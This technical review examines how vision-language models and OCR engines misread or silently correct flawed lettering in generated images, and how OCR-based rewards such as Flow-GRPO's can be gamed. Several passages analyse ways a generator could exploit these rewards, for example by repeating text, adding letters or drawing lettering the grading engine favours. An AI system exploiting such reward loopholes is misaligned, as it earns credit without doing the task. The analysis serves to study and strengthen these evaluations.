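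Yao and colleagues found that the models relied less on the image as the transcription grew longer. A plausible reason, based on the decoding formula, is that the image vectors stay the same while the growing text makes the next word easier to predict. Generators also make worse mistakes in longer texts, so a long poster may combine more spelling errors with a judge that depends less on the picture, though no experiment has tested this. The problem also occurs with short signs. In the generated scenes of Cheng, Wu and Chang, models restored the usual spelling of single misspelled words.

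Yao and colleagues propose a fix, Positional Perturbation and Attention Recycling (PAR), that also works without training. Language models of this type encode each token's position by rotating its vector through an angle. The first part of PAR adds structured noise to these angles, which presumably makes it harder for the model to continue a passage from memory. The second part detects when the model is overconfident in its language prior and shifts attention back to important regions of the image.

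PAR lowered the character error rate by 12%, with the largest benefit in long outputs, and maintained results on standard benchmarks. If the 12% is a relative reduction, an error rate of 5% would fall to 4.4%. This is a modest improvement for a judge, which would still misread most of the characters it misread before.

Wang and colleagues report that, without PAR, two small models preserved most of the planted errors when transcribing GlitchText. Qwen3.5-2B identified 76.48% of the errors and wrongly corrected 14.94%. Qwen3-VL-2B identified 83.91% and wrongly corrected 8.28%.

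### Whether a wrong word still depends on the image

A plausible wrong word does not prove that the model ignored the picture. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested this on scans of printed books, 90 pages of Ancient Greek with 1,966 lines and 3,197 separate lines of Arabic. They had each model reprocess its own transcription, once with the image and once without, and calculated for every token

image gain = log P(token | image, prompt) − log P(token | prompt)

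In both cases the model also had the text it had already written. A gain near zero means the token was almost as likely without the image. With natural logarithms, a gain of 2 means the image made the token about seven times as likely.

The researchers compared two kinds of error. In perceptual confusions, the model got the base letter right but the accent or a similar detail wrong. In lexical substitutions, it wrote a different word. If language priors cause lexical substitutions, those errors should have a lower image gain than perceptual confusions.

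On the Greek pages, lexical substitutions depended less on the image than perceptual confusions did in only one of the three models the researchers could analyse. That model was olmOCR-2-7B, which is specialised for transcription and had a median gain of 0.17 for lexical substitutions and 1.40 for perceptual confusions. The general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B showed the reverse, with median gains of 1.97 and 1.30, and Qwen3-VL-2B showed no significant difference. On the Arabic lines, lexical substitutions had the lower median gain in all three models, but the researchers did not test those differences for significance.

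So a general VLM can use the image and still output the wrong word, at least in Greek. The image may narrow the choice to a few similar words, and the language prior may then determine which one the model outputs. A developer who checks only whether the judge's answer changes when the image is removed could wrongly conclude that the judge reads faithfully.

When the VLMs misread a word, they also produced a real word more often than the traditional engines did. In Greek, 27.2% of the VLMs' misreadings were real words, compared with 17.1% for the traditional engine Kraken and 21.2% for Tesseract. In Arabic, the shares were 44.5% for the VLMs, 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract. The traditional engines probably produced real words by accident, as Tesseract seems to have done in the Amazon tests.

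### Fixes applied while the model is reading

Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried five interventions on models that they did not retrain. Two of them use contrastive decoding, which compares the model's token scores with the scores it gives when the image is noisy or missing. A token that scores highly either way loses ground, because its score probably comes from the language prior. For a method called M3ID, the corrected score is

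corrected score = (1 + w) × score with image − w × score without image

As an invented example, suppose E scores 8 with the image of the COFFEF sign and 7 without it, while F scores 7 with the image and 2 without it. Ordinary decoding outputs E. With w = 0.5, E gets 1.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 7 = 8.5 and F gets 1.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 2 = 9.5, so the model outputs F, the letter on the sign. In the researchers' settings, w starts near zero and reaches its maximum of 0.5 after about 20 tokens, so the correction gets stronger as the output gets longer, which fits the GlitchText finding.

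The other contrastive method, VCD, uses a noisy copy of the image instead of no image. The remaining interventions restricted the output to the expected script, rejected transcriptions of implausible length, and had a language model correct the finished text without seeing the page. The table gives the change in median character error rate in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

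| Intervention | Qwen3-VL-2B, Greek | Qwen3-VL-8B, Greek | Qwen3-VL-2B, Arabic | Qwen3-VL-8B, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3ID | −1.06 | −1.73 | +7.76 | +2.91 |
| VCD | +0.25 | +0.13 | −2.95 | −0.50 |
| Script restriction | +74.7 | +62.1 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Text-only correction | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.87 | +2.38 |

M3ID improved transcriptions in Greek but worsened them in Arabic. VCD improved them in Arabic and made no significant difference in Greek. Rejecting transcriptions by length improved no median in either language. M3ID's improvement of Qwen3-VL-8B's Greek transcriptions is unexpected under a simple theory, because the model's wrong words in Greek already depended strongly on the image. M3ID worsened the model's Arabic transcriptions, where the wrong words depended on the image less than its other errors did.

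These results do not directly contradict the reported gain from PAR, because Karamolegkou and colleagues did not test PAR and ran their interventions on the ordinary scans, not on the pages with altered letters. On ordinary scans the usual word is nearly always the right one, so a method that weakens the language prior can raise the error rate even if it would stop a model from reading COFFEF as COFFEE. GlitchText is closer to what a judge needs because it contains planted errors.

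However, the historical study undermines the assumption that shifting weight from text to image at reading time generally makes a model more faithful. The same method with the same settings helped on one script and did harm on another, and the correction by Liu, Shu and colleagues gained between 0.6 and 5.5 points depending on the model. No one has measured how PAR or any of the other methods affects the false-acceptance rate for generated signs, so developers would need to test such a fix on their own images. Text-only correction is unsuitable for a judge because it repairs spelling without using the image.

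### Decoding out of order

Dong, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MinerU-Diffusion* that writing from left to right encourages a model to continue a text instead of reading it. Their 2.5-billion-parameter model writes in blocks of 32 tokens. Each block starts out fully masked, and the model predicts all its tokens at once, keeps those it is confident about and predicts the rest again. It still writes the blocks in order, so it has all the earlier text as input when it starts a new one.

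The Semantic Shuffle test is meant to separate reading from guessing. It shuffles a growing proportion of the words in 112 English document images and renders the pages again in the same format. As the proportion rose, the accuracy of the left-to-right models fell sharply, while MinerU-Diffusion's stayed nearly constant. On ordinary pages, MinerU-Diffusion scored 88.94 on the benchmark OmniDocBench v1.5, compared with 90.67 for MinerU2.5, a related left-to-right model.

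The test changes the order of the words but leaves each one correctly spelled. It shows whether a model relies on predicting the next word, but a model could pass it and still turn COFFEF into COFFEE. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested both shuffled words and rearranged letters. Shuffling words raised the VLMs' median character error rate by at most 0.62 points in Greek and 1.65 in Arabic, whereas rearranging letters raised it by 10.55 to 42.45 points. Their finding that word order matters little is hard to reconcile with the sharp decline that Dong and colleagues report. The models may have stronger expectations about English sentences than about Ancient Greek ones. Letter tests are more relevant to judges of generated lettering, but Dong and colleagues did not run one.

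### Training a reader to keep what it sees

Retraining has produced larger gains than any fix applied at reading time. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train the two small Qwen models that read the text, rather than an image generator. On pages with planted errors, the reward combined edit similarity, which barely changes when the model restores a single altered word, with the share of altered words that the model copied exactly.

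GRPO alone works poorly when a model almost never writes the misspelling, because there is rarely a faithful transcription to reward. The researchers therefore added a teacher, a second copy of the model that receives the correct transcription as text and indicates which token should come next. The teacher's influence shrinks as the group's average reward rises, and it stops for any group in which one transcription scores at least 0.95.

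On CHAOS-Bench, a set of 500 academic paper pages with corrupted characters, the untrained Qwen3.5-2B copied 4.02% of the altered words exactly. It copied 51.47% with GRPO and 59.92% with the teacher. On GlitchText, the full method raised identification from 76.48% to 93.39% and cut wrong corrections from 14.94% to 3.40%. The model's score for ordinary document reading on OmniDocBench v1.6 also rose, from 80.06 to 91.18.

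The models trained with GRPO alone reached 98.06% on a separate set of 1,000 synthetic pages, but only 51.47% on CHAOS-Bench. A model trained on printed pages with planted errors would probably lose accuracy again on decorative lettering in a generated picture.

*HisDoc-OCR* (2026), a system for Chinese historical documents, uses an idea similar to the layer findings of Liu, Shu and colleagues. It trains the other layers to imitate the attention pattern of the most focused layer. It also gives extra weight in training to the first occurrence of each character, which depends more on the image than later ones do.

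He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a model to leave a space where it cannot read a character. Their dataset, KIE-HVQA, has 2,000 training examples and 400 test questions about identity cards, receipts and similar documents with blurred or covered text. Training rewards the model for copying clear characters, for including partly hidden characters that a person could still recognise but flagging them as anomalous, and for replacing unrecognisable characters with a space. If the word "Beautiful" has its "e" partly covered and its "ti" hidden, the right answer keeps the "e" and leaves a space for the "ti".

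The model is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL trained on worked examples and then with GRPO. The reward is a weighted sum of three edit similarities, for the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final answer. The trained model averaged 58.05 on the test, compared with 30.21 for GPT-4o and 35.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On unclear characters, it scored 61.34 and GPT-4o scored 36.13. Rewarding only the clear characters lowered the score on unclear ones to 44.15, so the model seems to need an explicit reward for handling unclear characters. The trained model's results on general OCR tasks barely changed.

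The comparison with GPT-4o probably exaggerates the difference in reading ability. GPT-4o scored only 22.78 on the clear characters, which it should recognise easily. Much of its deficit may be because it was unfamiliar with the task of sorting characters by legibility, which the trained model had practised.

A reader that leaves gaps would be useful for scoring generated images, because each gap counts as an error against the requested wording. The rule for partly hidden characters would not help with malformed but recognisable letters, such as the E with four arms, unless the judge also used the model's separate list of anomalous characters.

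## Testing judges on malformed lettering from image generators

In most tests so far, researchers planted misspellings in well-formed letters, but image generators also draw malformed characters. In a CVPR 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues introduce TextPecker, a model trained to mark these characters, and measure how well existing OCR engines and VLMs do the same.

The paper describes two failures. In misinterpretation, a reader relies on its language prior and reports an ordinary character or word where the image shows a flawed one. In invisibility, it overlooks a blurred or distorted region or treats it as containing no text. For example, if a sign shows COFFEE with a four-armed E and, below it, a smear where HOUSE should be, a reader that makes both mistakes returns only COFFEE.

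Zhu and colleagues write that both behaviours inflate the reward. On this sign, only the first does, because the missing HOUSE counts against the generator.

### How the annotators marked flawed characters

To collect flawed lettering, the researchers ran six image generators on English prompts, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the much stronger Qwen-Image, and four on Chinese prompts. An OCR engine produced a rough transcription of each image. Annotators then corrected it, using a special marker for each character with a structural distortion that impaired recognition. Where letters had fused too badly to count, they used a separate placeholder for the whole word.

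Under this scheme, a sign that reads COFFEF in clean letters contains no flaw, and its correct transcription is COFFEF without a marker. If the last letter is a shapeless blob, the correct transcription is COFFE followed by one marker.

The rough transcriptions came from the PP-OCR family of engines, which also includes one of the readers tested. Any mistakes the annotators missed would remain in the answer key and slightly favour that reader.

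The test set has 1,061 items. Each is a whole image or a region that the prompt specifies by its coordinates. Annotators labelled 861 items by hand, 417 whole images and 444 regions. The other 200 are synthetic, and half of them contain flawed characters. To make flawed Chinese characters, the researchers deleted strokes, swapped them or inserted strokes from other characters.

### Counting the flaws and transcribing the rest

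The researchers gave each reader two kinds of score. For spotting flaws, they counted the malformed characters that the reader marked and accepted the count if it was close enough to the true number N:

0.7 × N ≤ count ≤ N / 0.7

With ten malformed characters, any count from 7 to 14 passes. With one or two, only the exact count passes. Marker position does not matter, so a reader that marks the wrong three letters gets the same credit as one that marks the right three. The researchers calculated precision, recall and F1 from the items that passed.

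The other scores, recall and normalised edit distance, cover the well-formed text. Recall is the share of that text the reader returned, and a normalised edit distance of 0 is perfect. All the VLMs received the same instructions to transcribe all visible text and insert a marker for any character that was structurally flawed and unrecognisable.

The table gives the results for some of the readers. The first four columns of scores are for English.

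| Reader | Spotting flaws, whole image (F1) | Spotting flaws, marked region (F1) | Well-formed text returned, whole image | Well-formed text returned, marked region | Spotting flaws, whole Chinese image (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.265 | 55.6% | 39.8% | 0.226 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.235 | 41.5% | 30.0% | 0.059 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | 0.214 | 0.141 | 73.6% | 41.8% | 0.121 |
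| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.034 | 80.7% | 76.1% | 0.017 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.183 | 0.293 | 75.9% | 55.1% | 0.153 |
| PP-OCRv5 | 0.000 | not tested | 72.0% | not tested | 0.024 |

No general-purpose VLM scored above 0.214 for spotting flaws in whole English images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.862 after Zhu and colleagues trained it on their annotated images and on synthetic ones.

The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B returned the most well-formed English text but found almost no flaws. GPT-5 found more flaws but returned little more than half of the text. The researchers used the marking instructions for both tasks, so a model that marks well-formed letters as flawed also loses points for transcription. GPT-5 might therefore transcribe better if simply asked to copy the text.

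On Chinese text, the models were similarly poor at spotting flaws and much better at transcription. Doubao-Seed-1.6 without its reasoning stage was the best general-purpose VLM at spotting flaws, scoring 0.228. Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 94.3% of the well-formed Chinese text and PP-OCRv5 transcribed 92.1%. Leaving out the synthetic characters did not make the test easier, as InternVL3-8B's score for spotting flaws in whole Chinese images fell from 0.153 to 0.106.

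Every untrained VLM returned less of the text on marked regions than on whole images, in both languages. In English, however, the score for spotting flaws rose on marked regions for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and InternVL3-8B, barely changed for Qwen3-VL-8B and fell for Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking.

Some of the loss in transcription probably comes from failing to locate the region. The prompt gives the region's position as four numbers, and a model that cannot map them onto the image will transcribe the wrong text. Qwen3-VL-8B has built-in support for such coordinates and lost only 4.6 points in English, although InternVL3-8B, which also supports them, lost 20.8. A developer could avoid this problem by sending only a crop of the region. Cropping would also remove the surroundings, which made models more likely to restore the usual spelling in the generated scenes of Cheng, Wu and Chang.

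### What the low scores measure

Zhu and colleagues conclude that leading VLMs and OCR engines largely fail to perceive malformed characters. PP-OCRv5's score of zero in English is weak evidence for this, because it would have scored zero even if it had detected every flaw. It is a traditional engine that takes no written instructions and can output only the characters it was built to recognise, so it could not follow the instruction to mark malformed characters. Its tiny Chinese score may come from stray symbols that the scoring counted as markers. Two OCR-specialised VLMs, GOT-OCR-2.0 and MonkeyOCR, also scored zero in English, perhaps because they were never trained on such a task.

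An engine can also penalise a flaw without marking it, for example by reading the four-armed E as B. For a judge, it matters whether the reader replaces a malformed character with the requested one, a different one or nothing. The paper gives examples of both failures it names, but its scores do not separate these three outcomes, so a false-acceptance rate cannot be calculated from them.

The low scores of the general-purpose VLMs are better evidence, since these models can follow written instructions. But the instructions were to add a marker only where a character was both flawed and unrecognisable. The four-armed E is flawed but easy to recognise, so a model that followed the wording exactly would leave it unmarked. The annotators' definition, a distortion that impairs recognition, is also open to interpretation. A model trained on their labels learns how they applied it, which may explain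 some of the gap between 0.862 and the other scores.

The tolerance makes the test strict as well. A reader that finds six of ten malformed characters gets no credit for that image. The published figures suggest that GPT-5 noticed flaws more often than its F1 of 0.170 implies. Suppose that recall is the share of flawed images for which the reader's count was accepted, and that precision is the same number of images as a share of those where the reader marked anything. Dividing recall by precision then gives the number of images the reader flagged for each image that contained a flaw:

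GPT-5: 0.150 / 0.196 = 0.77
Qwen3-VL-8B: 0.017 / 0.286 = 0.06

On this reading, GPT-5 flagged 77 images for every 100 flawed ones but gave an acceptable count for only 15. Some of the 77 may have been flawless, so this is not a detection rate. But a pass-or-fail judge only has to notice that something is wrong, and GPT-5 may be better at that than at counting. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged almost nothing and would probably let most malformed characters through. The recall figures are consistent with a set of roughly 120 flawed English images, so a different result on one image would change them by nearly a percentage point.

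Counting malformed characters is also a different skill from rejecting a misspelled word. A reader could mark every warped letter correctly and still transcribe a cleanly drawn COFFEF as COFFEE, or copy COFFEF faithfully and miss a warped stroke. The transcription scores are more relevant to judging spelling because the answer key records the letters in the image, not the requested wording. However, they don't separate misspellings the reader corrected from ordinary misreadings, missed words and misplaced markers.

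*Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports further evidence of misinterpretation from a separate group. The researchers asked models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find invalid characters in handwritten Chinese. Most did extremely poorly. Their main failure was what the researchers call forced normalization, in which the model reads a malformed character as the closest familiar one and so reports no error. Other models flagged many characters but confused malformed ones with ones that were merely hard to read.

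These two patterns resemble those of Qwen3-VL-8B, which marked almost nothing, and GPT-5, which marked a good deal but seldom got the count right. Li and colleagues also tested five bilingual people on 1,000 items sampled from their full benchmark, which includes emoji and scientific symbols. The people were good at recognising individual symbols, a task on which many models were weak. Errors in human handwriting differ from those of image generators, so the study is better evidence that the failure exists than of how often it occurs.

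### GPT-4.1 as a judge of readability

*Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* evaluates a VLM judge more favourably. The researchers had image generators write out solutions to problems. To tell whether poor results came from bad reasoning or illegible text, they asked GPT-4.1 to count all the visible characters in an image and how many of them a person could read clearly. The image's readability rating was the share of characters that were clear.

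To check GPT-4.1's ratings, the researchers labelled 400 images by hand. For half of the images, the generator had to copy a passage, and for the other half it had to solve a mathematics problem. Each label was a number between 0 and 1, and a readable but slightly blurred character counted as half a character. The Pearson correlation between the ratings and the labels was 0.785 over all 400 images and 0.920 after the researchers removed eight outliers. The average rating was 0.972 and the average label 0.954. They concluded that the ratings are a reliable proxy in most cases.

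The eight outliers matter most for a judge. In each, the human label marked more than 30% of the characters as unreadable, while GPT-4.1 rated about 95% as clear. They make up only 2% of the sample, but most of the images were clear, so they could be a large share of the bad ones. GPT-4.1 also found fewer unclear characters on average, 2.8% compared with 4.6% in the human labels. The rule that a slightly blurred character counts as half may explain some of that difference.

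The labels also ignored spelling. The agreement shows that GPT-4.1 can usually tell sharp text from blurred text on these pages, but not whether it would notice COFFEF. The agreement is evidence against the broadest version of the claim that VLMs cannot perceive flawed lettering, since even a rough readability rating requires some sensitivity to flaws.

### Two OCR engines on the same images

To check whether their results depended on the OCR engine, the researchers also transcribed the copied passages with both PaddleOCR, the toolkit that includes PP-OCRv5, and DeepSeek-OCR, and compared each transcription with the requested text. GPT-Image-1.5 appears twice in the table because they ran it at two quality settings. The last column gives the share of images in which GPT-4.1 rated all the text as readable.

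| Generator | Character error rate, PaddleOCR | Character error rate, DeepSeek-OCR | Word error rate, PaddleOCR | Word error rate, DeepSeek-OCR | Fully readable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5, medium | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.347 | 0.351 | 90.5% |
| GPT-Image-1.5, low | 0.263 | 0.240 | 0.613 | 0.511 | 36.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.426 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.651 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.732 | 0.716 | 75.8% |
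| Flux.2 Pro | 1.352 | 1.553 | 1.450 | 1.648 | 88.6% |

Both engines rank the generators in the same order, and most of their error rates are close. Flux.2 Pro's rates exceed 1 because it often added text the prompt did not request, and each extra character or word counts as an error.

This agreement is reassuring for a benchmark that only ranks generators by large differences. It does not show that either engine reads literally, because two engines that make the same mistake also agree. DeepSeek-OCR did transcribe some misspelled words as correctly spelled in the Amazon tests.

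The word error rates for GPT-Image-1.5 at low quality differ by about 10 points between OCR engines, and DeepSeek-OCR's is lower. GPT-4.1 rated 97.1% of the characters in those images as clear, but most of the images contained some unclear characters. DeepSeek-OCR may have read the unclear words better, or it may have guessed them from the rest of the sentence. Comparing the transcription with the requested text cannot distinguish these explanations, since a correct guess and a correct reading produce the same string. Qwen-Image also had few fully readable images, but the engines' error rates hardly differed on them, so unclear lettering alone does not explain the gap.

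PaddleOCR also outputs a confidence score for the characters it recognises. The average score was 0.941 for Flux.2 Pro and 0.951 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, despite both models' high error rates. The score can be high for every letter on a page full of unrequested text, so it is a poor substitute for comparing the wording with the text requested.

### Why plain pages may be easier to judge

The researchers asked the generators for a flat, front-facing page with a single column of paragraph text on a pure white background, in the style of a LaTeX document, which rules out slanted signs, decorative fonts and objects in front of the letters. They also dropped two weak generators, SDXL and TextDiffuser-2, whose lettering was often unrecognisable even in short passages. Most of the text GPT-4.1 rated was therefore clear. By contrast, the images that Zhu and colleagues collected include output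 from older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tested VLMs on tasks presented as images of text and found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. A handwriting font reduced accuracy the most, while inverted colours and a monospaced font had little effect. The models also performed well on natural document images. The researchers attribute this pattern to the kinds of images the models saw in training. They measured correct answers to the tasks, not exact copying, but a model that has trouble with a handwriting font will probably also have trouble with an ornate café sign.

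Plain pages may be harder to judge in one respect, because their text is easier to predict. The copied passages came from Wikipedia and ran from 64 to 512 words, and long, familiar text helps a language model predict the next word. Relying on those predictions is the weakness that GlitchText exposes. A model could therefore read the clean type easily and still read some of the generator's mistakes as the correct words.

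### Judges released in 2026

GPT-4.1 and the general-purpose VLMs that Zhu and colleagues tested date from 2025, and Li and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier. The TextPecker project page provides the data and evaluation code for repeating the test but lists no results for newer judges.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that hallucinations frequently lead VLM judges to "falsely validate erroneous typography". They make this claim in a review of earlier work and give no measured rate. Their own benchmark, *WeGenBench* from Tencent, has 2,000 prompts for text rendering and uses both OCR models and VLMs to score lettering.

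Newer models may well do better. Gemini 3 Flash was among the more faithful models at reading planted misspellings, but those letters were well formed, so the results do not show how it would read a malformed letter, such as an E with four arms.

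## Rewards that compare an OCR reading with the requested words

A developer who doubts that a vision-language model reads text exactly as it appears can instead use a conventional OCR engine and write code to compare its output with the requested words. The text reward that Liu and colleagues released with *Flow-GRPO* works this way. GPT-4o wrote their 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts.

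### The Flow-GRPO reward, rule by rule

According to Zhang and Liu, who analysed the released models, PaddleOCR reads the image, and the code converts both the reading and the requested text to lower case and removes their spaces. The reward is then the usual edit similarity, cut off at zero:

reward = 1 − min(d, L) / L

where d is the edit distance between the two strings and L is the length of the requested text. There is one exception: if the requested string occurs anywhere in the reading, the code sets d to 0. The formula in the *Flow-GRPO* paper is equivalent, but the paper does not mention the exception.

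The table applies these rules to invented readings of a sign that should say COFFEE HOUSE, so L is 11.

| OCR reading | Edit distance | d in the reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee HOUSE | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| COFFEEHOUSE | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| COFFEE HOUSEE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| COFFEE HOUSE COFFEE HOUSE | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| COFFEE HOUSE OPEN DAILY | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| COFFEF HOUSE | 1 | 1 | 0.909 |
| COFFEF HOUSE OPEN DAILY | 10 | 10 | 0.091 |
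| HOUSE COFFEE | 8 | 8 | 0.273 |

Ignoring capitals is reasonable when the OCR engine cannot reliably tell a large C from a small one, but it gives full reward to a brand name in the wrong case. Ignoring spaces avoids penalizing correct signs when the engine drops a space, but it also accepts NOW HERE for NOWHERE.

The exception for contained strings lets through the most errors. It presumably exists so that a shop's opening hours do not count against a correct name, but it also accepts repeated text, stray gibberish and extra letters at either end. A sign that misspells COFFEE HOUSE as COFFEE HOUSEE earns full marks even if the OCR engine reads every letter correctly. The code then makes the same error as a VLM that corrects the spelling as it reads. Short requests are especially likely to match by accident, because STEAK contains TEA and, without spaces, CAR TYRES contains ART. Such matches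 were probably rare in Zhang and Liu's tests, which used strings of 5 to 27 characters.

The exception also makes the reward change abruptly. COFFEE HOUSE OPEN DAILY scores 1, but changing one letter in the name drops the score to 0.091, because all the surplus characters then count. When several images in a group have the right name, they all score 1, so training does not favor the ones without unrequested words.

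### Why the mean reward is so much higher than the exact-match rate

Zhang and Liu drew 200 prompts at random from the 1,018 released for testing, none of which was used in training. Training raised the mean reward from 0.54 to 0.92 and the share of images with a reward of exactly 1 from 0.19 to 0.64. They describe this share as the rate at which the engine reads the text back verbatim, but by their definition it includes every reading that scores 1 in the table above. The share of signs with exactly the requested text, capitals and spacing may therefore be lower, by an amount they do not report.

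The two figures differ because the mean gives partial credit. If a share p of the images scores 1 and the others average s, then

mean reward = p + (1 − p) × s

Before training, s was (0.54 − 0.19) / 0.81 = 0.43, and after training it was (0.92 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.78. For a 15-letter text, a score of 0.78 corresponds to about three wrong letters, so a sign that is clearly wrong to a customer still counts as 0.78 of a point in the average.

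The mistakes were also concentrated in some of the images. If each letter had an independent 92% chance of being right, only 29% of 15-letter signs would be perfect. The actual rate was 64%, and most failures were on strings that were already difficult. The trained model was right in 35% of its attempts at the 42 strings that the untrained model never rendered correctly in 32 tries, and in 93% of its attempts at the 15 strings that the untrained model usually got right.

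Longer strings were harder for both models. The last column of the table shows how many images the untrained model must draw for its chance of at least one success to equal the trained model's chance with a single image.

| Length of requested string | Strings | Reward of 1, untrained | Reward of 1, trained | Attempts to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 characters | 80 | 28% | 73% | 10 |
| 14 to 16 | 58 | 16% | 65% | 14 |
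| 17 or more | 62 | 10% | 51% | 11 |
| All | 200 | 19% | 64% | 12 |

A user could therefore match the trained model on average by drawing 12 pictures with the untrained one and keeping any that PaddleOCR accepts. For some strings, training achieved more than such selection could. The trained model correctly rendered, at least once, 37 of the 42 strings that the untrained model never got right. Neither model ever succeeded on the other five, which include "subsequently" and "E=mc²". The equation may have failed because of the OCR engine, since an engine that cannot output a raised 2 would reject even a perfect rendering.

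Partial credit also limits one way of exploiting the reward. A generator could write the text twice, since one correct copy is enough. Suppose each copy is independently correct with probability q. If both are wrong, the reading is about twice as long as the request and the reward is near zero, so the expected reward for two copies is about 1 − (1 − q)². The expected reward for a single copy is q + (1 − q) × s, where s is the average reward for a wrong copy. This is higher whenever s exceeds q. With q = 0.64 and s = 0.78, two copies earn 0.87 on average and one earns 0.92. Without partial credit, repeating the text would always earn a higher expected reward if one correct copy were still enough.

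### One engine for training and grading

Both papers evaluate images with the same OCR engine that supplied the training reward, so its consistent mistakes can influence the generator during training and then count as successes in the evaluation.

The generator might also learn to draw letters that this engine can read more easily. As an invented example, suppose the generator spells 70% of signs correctly both before and after training. If the engine rejects 40% of the correct signs before training but only 10% afterward, because the lettering is plainer, the measured accuracy rises from 42% to 63% with no improvement in spelling. Neither paper shows that this happened. Grading the same images with a second engine, or having people read a sample, would show how much of the gain depends on PaddleOCR.

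Optimising the reward can also make images worse in ways that it does not measure. Liu and colleagues reached a text accuracy of 0.93 without the penalty on drift from the original model, and 0.92 with it. But without the penalty, scores on a separate set of general prompts fell from 4.07 to 3.66 on DeQA, a model that rates image quality, and from 0.87 to 0.58 on ImageReward, which predicts human preferences. With the penalty, the scores were 4.06 and 0.95.

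### Adding confidence, similarity and a penalty

Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *VAR RL Done Right*, trained the image generator NextFlow with a more elaborate reward. Its reader is PP-OCRv5, which also gives each word it reads a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward compares the texts word by word:

Reward = Comp + Sim − Pen

Comp, for completeness, is the average over the requested words of the confidence with which the engine read that exact word, or 0 if it did not find the word. If the word appears several times, the lowest confidence counts, which discourages repetition. Sim, for similarity, finds the closest word in the reading for each requested word and averages

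(1 − edit distance / length of the longer word) × confidence

Pen penalises surplus and missing characters, regardless of their order:

Pen = 0.6 × (difference in character counts) / (total characters in both texts)

The next table shows the scores that both rewards give the same invented readings. The calculations use a confidence of 0.95 for every word and count both surplus and missing characters in Pen. The highest possible score is 1 for Flow-GRPO and 2 for the reward of Sun and colleagues, so scores are comparable only within a column.

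| OCR reading | Flow-GRPO reward | Comp + Sim − Pen |
|---|---|---|
| COFFEE HOUSE | 1 | 1.90 |
| coffee HOUSE | 1 | 1.90 |
| HOUSE COFFEE | 0.273 | 1.90 |
| COFFEE HOUSE OPEN DAILY | 1 | 1.73 |
| COFFEE HOUSE COFFEE HOUSE | 1 | 1.70 |
| COFFEE HOUSEE | 1 | 1.32 |
| COFFEF HOUSE | 0.909 | 1.29 |
| COFFEEHOUSE | 1 | 0.48 |

The newer reward fixes most of the problems. It lowers the score for extra or repeated text, no longer accepts an extra letter at the end, and deducts about a third of the score for one wrong letter instead of an eleventh. Wrong capitals still pass because the comparison ignores case.

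None of this reward's three terms depends on word order, so THE MAN BIT THE DOG earns full marks when the prompt asked for THE DOG BIT THE MAN. Ignoring order helps when an OCR engine returns the lines of a correct sign in the wrong order, which the Flow-GRPO reward penalizes heavily. A missing space now lowers the score sharply, so a correct sign loses three quarters of its score if the engine drops a space when reading it.

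Weighting the reward by the OCR engine's confidence can penalize a badly drawn letter that the engine still identifies, if the flaw lowers that confidence. A decorative font may lower it too. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the reward for a correctly spelled sign drops from 1.90 to 1.60, about half the drop caused by a wrong letter.

With this reward, NextFlow's word accuracy on the CVTG-2K benchmark rose from 55.4% to 78.4%, and its edit similarity from 0.782 to 0.908. Sun and colleagues changed the training algorithm at the same time, and their comparisons vary parts of the algorithm but never the reward, so their results do not show whether this reward works better than plain edit distance.

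### The case for an OCR engine

Conventional OCR engines take little computing time. In *PP-OCRv6*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the larger version of the previous generation, PP-OCRv5, took 0.32 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The instructions released with *Flow-GRPO* recommend 48 groups of 24 images, or 1,152 images, per round of training. At that speed, one processor would read them in about six minutes, and the 24 processors that Liu and colleagues used would need about 15 seconds.

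An OCR engine that runs locally is reproducible because a developer can keep the same version for years, whereas a company may change a hosted VLM without notice. Each run on the same image should also give the same string. The engine takes no written instructions, so the requested text cannot influence its reading.

Small changes to an image can still alter the OCR reading, so two almost identical signs can receive different rewards. An OCR system first finds the text and cuts it out, then recognises the characters. When Zhang and colleagues varied the margin around the cut-out text, the reading stayed the same at every setting for 54.82% of samples with the larger PP-OCRv5 and 75.32% with the largest PP-OCRv6.

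Random OCR errors do less harm than reading misspelled text as the requested words. They sometimes lower the reward of a correct sign, but they seldom turn a misspelling into exactly the requested word. Over many groups, correct signs still score higher on average, so training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

### How literally PP-OCRv5 reads

Tesseract copied scrambled words faithfully in the Amazon tests, but PP-OCRv5 is a different engine and may not do the same. There is still reason to expect it to read fairly literally, since its successor, PP-OCRv6, decodes with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The recogniser divides a line of text into narrow strips, predicts a character or a blank for every strip at once, then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks. Unlike a VLM, it does not feed the letters it has already read, such as COFFE, back into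 the model before choosing the next one.

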